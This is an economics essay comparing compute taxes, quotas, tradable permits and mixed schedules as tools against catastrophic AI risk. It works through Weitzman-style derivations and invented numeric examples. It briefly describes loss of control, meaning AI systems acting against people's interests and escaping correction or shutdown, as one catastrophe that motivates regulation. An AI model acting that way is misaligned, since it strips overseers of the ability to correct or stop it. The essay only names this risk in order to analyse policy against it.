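# Taxes or quotas on AI compute when the harms may be catastrophic

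## Taxes and quotas on AI compute: the basic terms

A compute tax is a charge on the computing power that companies use to build and run AI systems, and a compute quota is a limit on how much of it they may use. A government worried about the most capable systems could adopt either one to get frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models of their time, to use less compute than they otherwise would. No regulator can foresee how these developers will respond. A tax of one dollar per unit might halve a developer's use or barely change it, depending on what the developer expects to earn from its next model, and the developer knows far more about that than the regulator does.

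If a regulator knew all the costs and benefits, the choice between a tax and a quota would hardly matter. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that for any limit a regulator might set, there is ordinarily a price that leads firms to the same result. The two instruments give different results only when the regulator is unsure of the costs or the benefits. Neither then turns out exactly right, so the question is which comes closer to the best result. Weitzman's extreme case was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the aircraft is wasteful, because some could do it far more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight and waiting to see how many planes turn up is worse, because too few would mean disaster.

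### Compute and what developers use it for

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. It can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, or in chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. Converting between them requires only the chip's speed. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second does 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, or twelve days on 100,000 chips. The choice of unit matters for a long-lasting rule because a limit in chip-hours allows more computing as chips get faster, while a limit in operations does not. Neither unit accounts for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations.

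Regulators look to compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects, and large-scale AI work takes thousands of them in big buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can therefore detect compute, measure it and keep people from getting it. They also concede that some specialised models may be dangerous but need little compute, so a rule on large-scale computing would not cover them.

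A frontier developer uses its chips in three ways. It trains stronger models and runs the experiments that lead up to them. It does safety research, which includes testing models for dangerous behaviour and looking for ways to keep them under control. It also runs copies of finished models to answer customers' requests. The same chip can often switch between these uses from one day to the next. A tax on all compute therefore adds as much to the cost of a safety experiment as to that of a training run of the same size, and a developer short of compute decides for itself which to cut.

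### Harm that falls on others

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. Suppose one more ton of output earns a factory owner $50 after costs and does $80 of damage to the neighbours' health and property. The $50 is the marginal private benefit, the net value of one more unit to the person deciding. The $80 is the marginal harm, the expected harm to everyone else from that unit. The owner makes the ton anyway because the damage falls on others. A corrective tax charges the owner for that harm. At $80 per ton, the owner would not make this ton but could still profit from any ton worth more than $80 to them.

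The same reasoning applies to AI, but the numbers are much less certain. If a further million chip-hours of training raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten million, the expected harm would be $1 million, or one dollar per chip-hour. A developer who gained 60 cents from an extra chip-hour would still buy it, because other people would bear the dollar of harm. If the added chance were one in a hundred thousand, the marginal harm would be $100 per chip-hour, and nobody has measurements that could settle which figure is closer to the truth. Faivre and Cen also count higher electricity bills near data centres as an externality of AI, and those can at least be traced in a utility's accounts. They write that capability, probability and expected harm are all "inherently speculative" for catastrophic risk.

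The catastrophes at issue are loss of human control, in which AI systems act against people's interests and people can no longer correct or stop them, and large-scale misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, the report puts biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and possible loss of control under malfunctions. Its remaining category, systemic risks, covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which may also be serious but call for other remedies.

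### Tax, quota, permit and mixed rule

Under a **compute tax**, the regulator fixes the price of an extra unit, and the amount of compute varies. A developer keeps buying until the next unit is worth less to it than the tax. If the regulator has underestimated demand, compute grows past the intended level and the tax raises more revenue than planned. Faivre and Cen note the common objection that firms may treat such a tax as a fee and carry on. They answer that pricing an activity without forbidding it is a strength as well as a weakness. That answer is easier to accept for electricity use than for harm that no amount of revenue could repair.

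Under a **fixed quota**, the regulator sets how much compute each company or project may use, while the value of one more unit to those who cannot have it varies. Developers give up models, products and research that they would have produced with more compute. This loss is easy to overlook because no one is billed for it, and if the limit is too low, the loss can be very large without anyone outside the companies noticing.

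A **tradable permit** gives its holder the right to use or install one unit of compute, and the holder may sell it. The regulator fixes the total amount of compute but not the price of a permit or how compute is divided among companies. In a competitive market, the price shows roughly what an extra unit is worth to developers. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a theoretical paper that extends Weitzman's comparison, finds that fixed quantities can do better than tradable ones when the things being regulated are not perfect substitutes. This is a concern for compute because a careful developer could sell its permits to a reckless one, which would raise the danger without changing the total.

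A **mixed rule** combines a charge and a limit. A government might charge one dollar per chip-hour up to some level, five dollars above it, and allow nothing beyond a final ceiling. Or it might issue a fixed number of permits and promise to sell more whenever their price reaches a set figure, so that the limit rises if permits become too expensive. In each case the regulator fixes a schedule, and both price and quantity can vary within it. Weitzman knew of such schemes, including two-tiered prices, but set them aside because a single price or a single quantity is a simple message that people readily understand. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), a paper that borrows his title, drops this restriction and lets the regulator choose any schedule of payments, including an infinite payment, which amounts to a ban. If the total payment is plotted against the amount of compute, a flat tax is a straight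 line, and a quota stays at zero up to the limit and then shoots upward.

### Where a rule could apply

Compute reaches its users through a long chain of companies. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and specialised factories make them using lithography machines that very few companies can build. Server makers assemble the chips into racks, and data-centre operators install the racks and supply power and cooling. Some operators are cloud companies that rent computing time to developers, while some developers own their data centres. Developers train models and sell access to the public or to businesses that build products on them. Some firms do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models, so compute can pass between its divisions without a sale.

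A tax or a limit could attach at almost any link of this chain.

| Point of application | Who must pay or comply | What the rule reaches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers, importers, exporters or buyers | Every later use of the chip | Chips already in place; the purpose for which owners run them |
| Data centres | Operators | Installed capacity or computing time | Sites abroad |
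| Cloud rental | Cloud companies or their customers | Rented compute for any purpose | Developers that own their data centres |
| Research compute | Frontier developers | Experiments and training for stronger models | Research that a company books as customer service |
| Single training runs | The developer of the model | The largest runs | Runs just below the threshold; many small experiments |
| Customer use | AI companies or their customers | Answers that models produce for users | Training and research inside the company |

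*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for US governments that include a cloud computing tax, a tax on computer equipment, a tariff or export fee on AI chips, and a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. A token tax is convenient because companies already bill by the token, but tokens are a poor measure of computing. Less efficient models produce far more of them for the same task, as National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* explains. Quotas can also be applied in many ways. One idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss is to build physical limits into the connections between chips, so that owners could not link enough of them together for a very large training run.

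The best point at which to charge depends on where the harm arises. Faivre and Cen's rule of thumb is to charge close to the customer when harm grows with use, and close to production when the activity is itself harmful and hard to reverse. For catastrophic risk, this tends to favour charging close to production. A developer could lose control of a model inside its own laboratory before any customer sees it, and a tax on tokens would not have applied to the model's training. Misuse often happens through customer access, but a thief who copies the model doesn't need that access. A charge on rented data-centre compute would cover both training and customer service, but it would give large firms a reason to build their own facilities. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use too. Since internal use has no sale price, the charge would then have to be an amount per unit instead of a percentage.

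### Three reasons to tax compute

Much of the public argument in 2026 for a compute tax has little to do with catastrophe. The first reason given is revenue. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so a shift of income from wages to the owners of AI would shrink the tax base. The second is to slow job losses by making it less attractive to replace workers with machines. The third is to slow the development of dangerous systems. Al-Eqtisadiah's *ضريبة الحوسبة* ("Compute Tax"), an Arabic account of Wall Street Journal reporting, mentions all three and likens the third to a pollution tax. The executive summary of Ramzanali's paper covers revenue, layoffs, speculative investment, costs to local communities and corporate power, but not catastrophic risk.

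These purposes call for different tax designs. A tax for revenue works best when companies pay it and carry on much as before, but a tax meant to prevent catastrophe has failed if they do that, however much it raises. A tax to protect jobs belongs on the commercial use of AI and could reasonably exempt training, the activity that a tax against catastrophe most needs to cover. The economist Pascual Restrepo, quoted in Al-Eqtisadiah, asks why anyone would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. His objection is strong against a tax on all compute but much weaker against one on frontier training. The one link between revenue and safety is that the money could pay for inspectors. Faivre and Cen observe that US appropriations for 2026 gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million. But any other tax could also fund oversight. When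 the concern is catastrophic risk, the choice between a tax and a quota should depend only on how well each prevents catastrophe.

### Why act before the harm

After most accidents, the victims can sue, and the prospect of paying damages makes people careful in advance. This incentive is too weak when the damage exceeds what the culprit owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard account. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000, because $30,000 is the most anyone can collect. In Shavell's model, a party ought to choose the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the loss. A party that is indifferent to risk and has assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. If a developer worth $1 trillion could cause a catastrophe costing $50 trillion, its expected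 liability would be one-fiftieth of the expected harm, or zero if the catastrophe would destroy the courts or kill the victims.

Shavell distinguishes how carefully people carry out a risky activity from how much of it they do. His example is a utility that builds a nuclear plant only because it cannot lose more than its assets. Holding companies liable only when they are negligent gives them a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful company pays nothing, but for the same reason it does little to restrain the amount of activity. Taxes and quotas on compute instead restrain how much developers do and leave the care they take per unit of compute to other rules.

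Compulsory insurance is the main alternative for closing the gap. Companies will not buy enough cover voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the nuclear industry to propose strict but limited liability for frontier developers, with mandatory cover, and says that this would not replace regulation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, could monitor them and price their risks. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. Insurance could make developers more careful well before any disaster, but an insurer's assets are also limited, so it could not cover losses above some level.

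A rule set in advance may still be a bad one. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone, because parties may escape suit or be unable to pay, and the regulator knows too little about the risk. Using both is generally better in his model. Liability adds little when no company could pay for the catastrophe, so preventing it depends mostly on a regulator who has to set the tax or quota without knowing how dangerous the next unit of compute will be.

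## When a tax beats a quota under uncertainty

That regulator doesn't know how much harm an extra unit of compute does or how much the unit is worth to the developer. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that uncertainty about harm gives no reason on its own to prefer a tax or a quota, but uncertainty about the developer's benefit does. The better choice then depends on how steeply marginal harm rises with compute compared with how steeply the developer's marginal benefit falls. Weitzman wrote about producing something good, such as clean air, at an uncertain cost. His argument has to be reversed for compute, because the developer gets the benefit and everyone else bears the harm.

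### The derivation

Let Q be the compute a developer uses in a year, in billions of chip-hours, with prices in dollars per chip-hour. The marginal private benefit is

a + θ − bQ.

Here a is the regulator's best guess at what the first unit is worth, and b is the rate at which further units lose value as the developer runs out of good uses for them. The term θ stands for what the developer knows and the regulator does not, such as how promising its latest experiments look. It averages zero and has variance σ². Marginal harm is dQ, so the first unit does almost no harm and each further one does more. Adding up benefit and harm over all the units gives the net benefit to society:

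(a + θ)Q − (b + d)Q²/2.

Anyone who knew θ would choose the quantity at which marginal benefit equals marginal harm, Q = (a + θ)/(b + d). A regulator setting a quota can only use the average value of θ, which is zero, and so chooses Q = a/(b + d).

Under a tax t, the developer keeps adding compute until a + θ − bQ = t, so Q = (a − t)/b + θ/b. The regulator's choice of t changes the average, (a − t)/b, but not the swing, θ/b. The best tax is t = ad/(b + d), which makes average compute a/(b + d), the same as under the quota. The two instruments therefore differ only because the amount of compute swings under the tax.

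The swing does some good, because the developer uses more compute when compute is worth more. This adds σ²/b to the expected benefit. It also does damage. Harm rises and private benefit falls with every unit, so a year of high use loses more than a year of low use saves, and the expected loss is (b + d)σ²/(2b²). The tax's advantage over the quota is the difference:

σ²/b − (b + d)σ²/(2b²) = σ²(b − d)/(2b²).

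The tax does better than the quota when b is larger than d, and worse when b is smaller. A larger variance σ² widens the gap between them but does not change which one does better.

### A worked example

Suppose a = 10, b = 1 and θ is +2 or −2 with equal chance, so σ² = 4. The numbers in this example are invented. The table compares a case where marginal harm rises slowly (d = 0.25) with one where it rises fast (d = 4), and also shows what a regulator who knew θ would choose.

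| Marginal harm | Rule | Compute if θ = +2 | Compute if θ = −2 | Average net benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.25 | Quota of 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| d = 0.25 | Tax of $2 | 10 | 6 | 41.5 |
| d = 0.25 | Best choice if θ were known | 9.6 | 6.4 | 41.6 |
| d = 4 | Quota of 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| d = 4 | Tax of $8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| d = 4 | Best choice if θ were known | 2.4 | 1.6 | 10.4 |

When harm rises slowly, the ideal amount of compute varies a lot with θ. The tax keeps compute close to that amount and does $1.5 billion better than the quota. When harm rises fast, the ideal amount hardly changes, and the quota does $6 billion better. The tax then leads to far too much compute in one state, where the last chip-hour does $16 of harm and the developer pays $8 for it. In the other state, it leads to no compute.

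The level of harm does not affect this ranking. If each chip-hour in the d = 0.25 case caused an extra $5 of harm, marginal harm would be 5 + 0.25Q. The best quota would fall from 8 to 4 and the best tax would rise from $2 to $6, but the tax would still be ahead by exactly $1.5 billion. A constant amount of extra harm per chip-hour is therefore a reason for a stricter tax or a stricter quota, but not for choosing one over the other. To justify a cap on frontier AI instead of a tax, it is not enough that the technology is dangerous; the harm from each further chip-hour must also rise quickly as use grows.

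For a similar reason, uncertainty about harm doesn't affect whether a tax or a quota is better, unless it is correlated with θ. Let marginal harm be dQ + η, where η is unknown, averages zero and is independent of θ. Under a tax, developers decide how much compute to buy based on θ and the tax rate, not η. High harm is therefore as likely to coincide with low use as with high use, and the expected harm from η is zero under both instruments. If the regulator is unsure of the slope d itself, the formula uses the probability-weighted average of d. A 10% chance that d is 40 and a 90% chance that it is zero give an average of 4, which favours the quota as strongly as a certain 4 would.

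### How strongly developers respond

The slope b also determines how far a developer's compute use moves when θ or the tax changes. If b is very large, as when a developer cannot get more chips this year at any price, use barely moves and the tax and the quota give nearly the same result. If b is small, a slight error in the tax moves use far from the intended level. With d held at 0.25, lowering b from 1 to 0.1 takes the tax from $1.5 billion better than the quota to $30 billion worse.

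The two instruments are not equally exposed to this danger. As b approaches zero, the quota's advantage grows without limit, whereas the tax has a very large advantage only if b and d are both close to zero and b is still the larger. *Prices vs. Quantities* concludes that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities, because these are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. Weitzman also found that uncertainty about how strongly the producer will respond to a price favours quantities. A regulator with no experience of compute taxes would face this uncertainty.

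A tax compares better with fixed quotas when there are several developers, because it shifts compute towards whoever values it most and independent swings in their demand partly cancel. If the d = 4 case is split among four equal developers, each with its own independent θ, the tax does as well as fixed quotas. Tradable permits do better than both by about $1.5 billion, since they also shift compute to where it is worth most but keep the total fixed. If the developers' θs all move together, the developers respond like a single one and the original formula applies again. Much of the uncertainty about frontier compute may be shared in this way, because every developer wants more chips when larger models turn out to earn more than expected.

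All these results rest on simplifying assumptions. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* identifies its key ones as straight-line curves and an error that shifts the whole cost curve up or down. Neither is obviously right for AI, where one successful experiment might raise the value of the billionth chip-hour far more than that of the first. The formula is a good guide to which facts matter, but it would be a poor way to calculate an actual tax.

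### Harm that accumulates

So far we have assumed that each year's harm depends only on that year's compute. This fits some customer use reasonably well. If criminals use a model to run scams, for example, the harm mostly stops when they lose access. But research and training leave behind algorithms and finished models that remain available, and perhaps dangerous, for years.

Economists have studied this kind of problem mainly for carbon dioxide. In the model of Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, the cost of a rule depends on the amount emitted each year, but the harm depends on the accumulated stock. The tax's advantage becomes

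σ²(b − dPR)/(2b²),

where d is now the rate at which yearly harm rises with the stock. P measures how long an extra unit keeps doing harm. R is 1 when each year's shock is independent of the last and larger when high years tend to follow high years, because the errors under a tax then pile up instead of cancelling. The persistence factor is

P = (1 + r)/[1 + r − (1 + g)(1 − δ)²],

with r the discount rate, g the yearly growth in the slope of harm, and δ the share of the stock that decays each year.

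Persistence can reverse the result of the worked example. Take b = 1 and d = 0.25 as before, with r = 5%, no growth in g and independent shocks. If half the stock decays each year, P is about 1.3 and the tax is still better. If nothing decays, P is 21, dP is 5.25, and the quota is better by a wide margin. The quota becomes better once annual decay falls below about 11% of the stock.

Newell and Pizer nevertheless conclude that a tax on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. One year's emissions are very small compared with the stock already in the atmosphere, so marginal harm is almost constant over the range that one year's policy can affect. They also find that harm steep enough to justify a quota would usually justify deep cuts. In their results, a tax is generally better when the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%, unless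 the existing stock is under twenty times the yearly flow or benefits and costs diverge quickly. The simple model for compute has the same feature. If marginal harm starts at zero, d exceeds b only when the best quota is less than half of what the developer would use without a rule. A government that wants to cut compute by only a tenth therefore needs some further reason to choose a quota, such as a threshold just above the limit.

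Their exception for small stocks probably covers compute. If frontier compute doubles every year, each year's use exceeds the total of all previous years, so the stock is smaller than the annual flow rather than twenty times larger, as it is for carbon. A single year's policy can then move the stock into a range where marginal harm is very different, so the main reason for preferring a carbon tax does not apply to compute.

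### Technology shocks that last

Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, found a further reason to doubt the case for a carbon tax. Suppose an invention unexpectedly makes it cheaper to cut emissions. Because firms will keep using it, future emissions will also be lower, less carbon will accumulate, and a ton emitted today will do less harm than the regulator had expected. Emissions should therefore fall by less than Weitzman's model implies. A tax makes firms cut too much, while a quota leaves emissions unchanged, which may be closer to the ideal.

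Let φ be the ratio between the shift in marginal harm and the shift in marginal private benefit. The tax is better only if

d/b < 1 − 2φ.

In the d = 0.25 example, the tax does better than the quota by $1.5 billion when φ is zero and worse by $0.5 billion when φ is 0.5. When φ is 0.5 or higher, a quota does at least as well as a tax even if marginal harm is flat.

Slow adoption strengthens the effect, because a small change in today's costs then signals a larger change later. Karp and Traeger calibrated their model to carbon dioxide, with a regulator who revises the policy every five years. In their baseline, with a time preference of 1.5% a year, the tax is better only if firms adopt more than about 30% of a new technology within the five years, and Karp and Traeger estimate that the actual share is also about 30%. With a time preference of 0.5%, the quota is better in every scenario they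 tried. Small changes in assumptions were enough to overturn a near-consensus in favor of taxes.

They note that similar problems arise wherever a regulator's aim depends on the accumulated total of what it regulates, which seems to be true of research compute. An algorithm that makes chip-hours more productive will raise the value of compute now and in later years. Developers will then build up more capability, and if danger rises with the total, what they add today does more harm than the regulator expected. Marginal benefit and marginal harm rise together, and φ is positive. But a different advance might let developers reach the same capability with fewer chip-hours. An extra chip-hour would then be worth less to them but add more capability, so marginal benefit and marginal harm would move in opposite directions, which favours the tax.

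Both extensions depend on persistence, which is hard to judge for AI. A copied model does not decay, but the danger from it may fade as defenders patch the weaknesses it exploits or as safety research catches up, so δ could be well above 11%. Adoption is also likely to be quicker than in the energy industry, which weakens Karp and Traeger's effect. Frequent revision of the rule weakens it too, because errors have less time to build up if a regulator can correct the tax every few months. Weitzman's original model fits customer use better, while the stock models are more realistic for research and training. There, they make the case for a quota stronger than his formula suggests, but nobody can say by how much without an estimate of how fast the danger fades.

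Accumulation also affects whether developers should be allowed to save unused permits for later years. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests allowing this for pollutants that build up, since the year in which a ton is emitted matters little. The case is weaker for compute, because a developer could save its permits for one enormous training run.

### Permits with a price floor and ceiling

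Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed adding a fixed charge and a fixed payment to a system of tradable permits. A firm pays the charge on each unit beyond its permits, so the permit price cannot rise above the charge. Firms can also return spare permits for the fixed payment, which keeps the price from falling below that amount.

In the d = 4 example, the government might issue permits for 2 units, with a price ceiling of $9.60 and a floor of $6.40. If θ is +2, developers buy another 0.4 units at the ceiling price. If θ is −2, they sell 0.4 back to the government at the floor price. Compute is then 2.4 units in the first case and 1.6 in the second, which is the ideal amount in each. The average net benefit is $10.4 billion, compared with $10 billion for the plain quota and $4 billion for the tax. If θ had more than two possible values,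 the floor and ceiling could only approximate the ideal, but the combination would still do at least as well as either instrument alone, because a pure tax and a pure quota are both special cases of it.

The ceiling needs to be set carefully when the harm could be catastrophic, because above the permitted quantity the scheme is simply a flat tax. Suppose θ turned out to be +6, a value the regulator had never considered. Developers would buy permits at $9.60 until they reached 6.4 units, twice the ideal amount of 3.2, and the last chip-hour would do $25.60 of harm. The drawback of the floor is that the government would pay some of the richest companies in the world not to use compute.

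### A tax rate that rises with compute

The tax rate can instead rise with the marginal harm. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that quotas beat taxes in Weitzman's comparison only because he restricted taxes to a single fixed rate. If the total tax equals the total expected harm, the developer pays dQ for its next unit, which is the marginal harm. It then stops where a + θ − bQ = dQ, which is the ideal point for any value of θ, even one the regulator did not anticipate. In the d = 4 example, the total tax is 2Q². A developer with θ = +2 chooses 2.4 units and pays about $11.5 billion, and one with θ = −2 chooses 1.6 units and pays about $5.1 billion.

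Such a schedule requires less knowledge than the simpler rules, though it looks more complicated. The formulas for the best quota, a/(b + d), and the best flat tax both contain the developer's benefit curve as well as the harm, while the rising schedule contains only the harm term, d. Setting a floor and ceiling for permits requires a view of how θ might vary, and Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, note that exact formulas for the best values exist only under very special conditions. Weitzman objects that people understand simpler rules more readily, and Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already read their income tax from a table.

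They also argue that a quota is not safer when the harm is uncertain, contrary to common belief. A quota amounts to a payment schedule that jumps at the limit, and that shape is unlikely to match anyone's estimate of expected harm. Their proof uses a hypothetical ruler who can observe θ but knows only as much about harm as the regulator. This ruler would balance the developer's benefit against expected harm, and a developer taxed an amount equal to expected harm would make the same choice. They assume that expected harm is the right thing to minimise and that harm is unconnected with θ, although they expect a modified schedule to beat a quota even without the second assumption.

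A rising schedule is harder to apply when there are several developers. If the danger depends on total compute, the right rate for each developer depends on how much the others use, and nobody knows the total until everyone has reported. Kaplow and Shavell suggest announcing the rate at the end of a period such as a week, and think firms could predict it well enough. Predicting it would be much harder for a developer committing to a three-month training run than for a factory. Giving every developer the same fixed schedule avoids this problem but misallocates compute. If the rate per chip-hour rises by $2 with each unit, a developer using 3 units pays $6 for its last chip-hour and a developer using 1 unit pays $2. Moving a little compute from the smaller developer to the larger would add $4 of value per chip-hour without changing the total. A large developer could also set up a subsidiary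 on paper just to get the low rates.

Kennedy and colleagues looked for the best compromise among schedules that treat all firms alike, including the stepped rates that many water and electricity utilities already charge. The best schedule is steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about the industry as a whole and flatter when firms differ in ways it can observe. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, so one favors a steeper schedule and the other a flatter one. If the danger comes from how far a single developer pushes its own models, each developer should face its own rising schedule, and the misallocation is no longer a problem. Permits with a price floor and ceiling are more attractive if the danger comes from the industry's total compute, because trading gives every developer the same marginal price.

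A regulator could also correct its rule by watching how much compute developers use or what they pay for permits. For harm that accumulates, *Regulating Stock Externalities* (2018) finds simple rules that achieve the best possible result under uncertainty, as long as a future market exists. But developers can exploit such corrections. Under a tax, they could use less compute than they want this year to make it look less valuable to them, so that the regulator sets a lower rate next year. A catastrophe could also happen before the regulator corrects the rule.

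Any tax requires a reliable count of the units each developer uses, while a quota requires only a check that the developer has stayed within the limit. *Prices vs. Quantities* notes that such a check can be much cheaper than continuous measurement. For compute, this may favour a limit on very large training runs over a charge on every chip-hour.

Each of these rules also depends on an estimate of how fast harm rises. Suppose the regulator believes that d is 0.25 when it is really 4. The average net loss is then $80 billion under the quota of 8, about $83 billion under the rising schedule and $86 billion under the flat tax. A quota based on the correct estimate would have produced a gain of $10 billion. In this example, the mistake about harm costs $90 billion, roughly fifteen times the $6 billion lost by choosing the flat tax over the quota.

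## How catastrophic harm changes the comparison

A common view is that catastrophic risk calls for caps and gradual harm for taxes. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that caps are better when harm jumps suddenly and taxes when it rises smoothly. Hard caps may therefore suit loss of control and catastrophic misuse, which either cause a catastrophe or don't, and taxes may suit unemployment.

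The first part of this argument agrees with Weitzman's comparison of slopes, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, its probability can rise evenly with compute. Suppose every billion chip-hours adds one chance in ten thousand of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. The expected harm is then a constant $5 per chip-hour. As the earlier d = 0.25 example showed, a constant extra harm raises the best tax but doesn't change its advantage over the best quota. The case for a cap needs further support, such as a link between the danger and developers' demand, or a level of compute at which the danger suddenly begins.

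### When more valuable compute is also more dangerous

Weitzman assumed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that the regulator's errors about cost and benefit are independent, because they usually have different causes. In his air-pollution example, the cost depends on technology and the benefit of cleaner air depends on the weather. With frontier AI, a single discovery may change both the cost and the benefit of limiting compute. If larger models prove able to work for weeks without help, developers will earn more from each chip-hour, and a model that escapes control or is misused will be able to do more damage.

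Let marginal harm be dQ + η as before, but now let η be connected with θ, the shock to the developer's benefit. Under a tax, the developer uses θ/b more than average, so it uses most when η tends to be high. This adds cov(θ, η)/b to the expected harm, where the covariance, cov(θ, η), is the average of the two shocks multiplied together. A binding quota holds use constant, so the correlation costs nothing. The tax's advantage becomes

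σ²(b − d)/(2b²) − cov(θ, η)/b.

With b = 1 and d = 0.25, this is 1.5 minus the covariance, so a covariance above 1.5 reverses the ranking. When the two shocks always have the same sign, the ranking reverses if news that makes a chip-hour worth $2 more also raises its harm by more than 75 cents.

The economist Robert Stavins published the result in 1996 and explained it for a pollution tax in *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy* (2019). Under a tax, firms clean up less when control costs are unexpectedly high. If costs and benefits are positively correlated, this is also when cleaning up tends to be worth most. A negative correlation makes the tax better than the slopes alone suggest.

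When the possible harm is catastrophic, even a weak connection between harm and demand can make a quota better than a tax. Suppose the $5 of expected harm per chip-hour comes from a 5% chance that AI is very dangerous and each chip-hour does $100 of harm, and a 95% chance that this harm is zero. If the dangerous case is equally likely to come with high or low demand, the tax is still better by $1.5 billion. If it comes with high demand 57.5% of the time, which a regulator could hardly tell from 50%, the two instruments are equal, and above that the quota is better.

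The correlation between a model's danger and its value may also be negative. A better method of keeping models under control would make them both safer and more useful to customers, and evidence of danger might deter customers. Stavins treats the size of the correlation effect for carbon as an empirical question, and it is one for AI too. The case for a positive correlation is stronger for general advances in capability, because the skills that make a model valuable are often the ones that make it dangerous.

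Karp and Traeger's ratio φ describes the special case in which η is always the same fraction of θ. They point out that a quota can be ideal even when marginal harm is almost flat. If every extra dollar of private value comes with an extra dollar of harm, the best amount of compute doesn't change, and a quota keeps it fixed.

### Thresholds the regulator can and cannot locate

*The Song Remains Not the Same* (Horan and Shortle, 2021) lists smooth quadratic curves for total costs and benefits among the assumptions behind Weitzman's slope rule. Threshold harm, which is small up to some level and very large beyond it, does not fit such a curve, so the comparison of taxes and quotas has to start from the harm itself.

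As before, the marginal private benefit is 10 + θ − Q, with θ equal to +2 or −2. Suppose the only harm is a catastrophe that costs $100 billion and happens if compute passes a threshold. (The figure is low for a catastrophe, but it keeps the numbers close to those in the earlier examples.) If the regulator thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 units, each unit adds a 2% chance of crossing it. Expected harm therefore rises by a constant $2 per chip-hour, even though the actual harm would occur all at once. The best quota is 10 units, which restricts developers only when θ is +2, because they want no more than 8 units when θ is −2. The best tax, $2 per chip-hour, does $1 billion better than this quota.

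Now suppose the regulator knows that the threshold lies between 9 and 10. Nine units are safe, and the next one makes the catastrophe certain. Under a quota of 9, developers use the ideal amount in both cases, 9 units when θ is +2 and 8 when it is −2. A tax has to be $3 to keep developers at 9 when θ is +2, but the same tax reduces their use to 5 when θ is −2, although 8 would be safe. The quota is better by $2.25 billion.

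| Where the threshold may lie | Expected harm of one more chip-hour | Net benefit of the best quota ($ billion) | Net benefit of the best tax ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | $2 throughout | 33 (quota of 10) | 34 (tax of $2) |
| 5 to 25 | Zero up to 5, then $5 | 37.5 (quota of 5) | 37.5 (tax of $3) |
| 9 to 10 | Zero up to 9, then $100 | 49.75 (quota of 9) | 47.5 (tax of $3) |

In the middle row, the regulator has some idea of where the danger begins, and the tax and the quota do equally well. But a narrower range alone does not ensure that the quota matches the tax. If the threshold lies between 0 and 10, the best quota is zero and a tax of $10 does $1 billion better, because no amount of compute is safe and every unit up to 10 adds the same risk. A quota is valuable when the regulator knows of a useful amount of compute that is probably safe and has reason to think the danger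 rises steeply just above it.

The $2.25 billion probably understates what the cap is worth in the last row, because the regulator there knows that θ cannot exceed +2. If θ were +3, developers paying the $3 tax would use 10 units and the catastrophe would be certain, while a quota would still stop them at 9. Growth in demand has the same effect. felipecalerof notes that a tax slows developers less as they become willing to pay more, and that it would be very difficult to choose a tax rate that prevents training runs above, say, 10^27 operations.

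The quota does worse than the tax if the regulator is confident but wrong about the threshold. If the threshold is actually 6 units, developers cross it under the quota of 9 whether demand is high or low. Under the $3 tax, they use just 5 units when demand is low, so they cross it only when demand is high.

### A test with climate catastrophes

The closest direct test of these ideas is Pizer's *Climate Change Catastrophes* (2003), which used a version of DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. Pizer let 13 parameters vary at random, added shocks to economic growth, and looked for the carbon tax and the tradable-permit limit that did best on average across more than a thousand possible states of the world. Each policy followed a path fixed at the start and ran from 2010 to 2060. He assumed that emissions then fell to 6 billion tons of carbon a year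 at no cost, which keeps the distant future from dominating the results.

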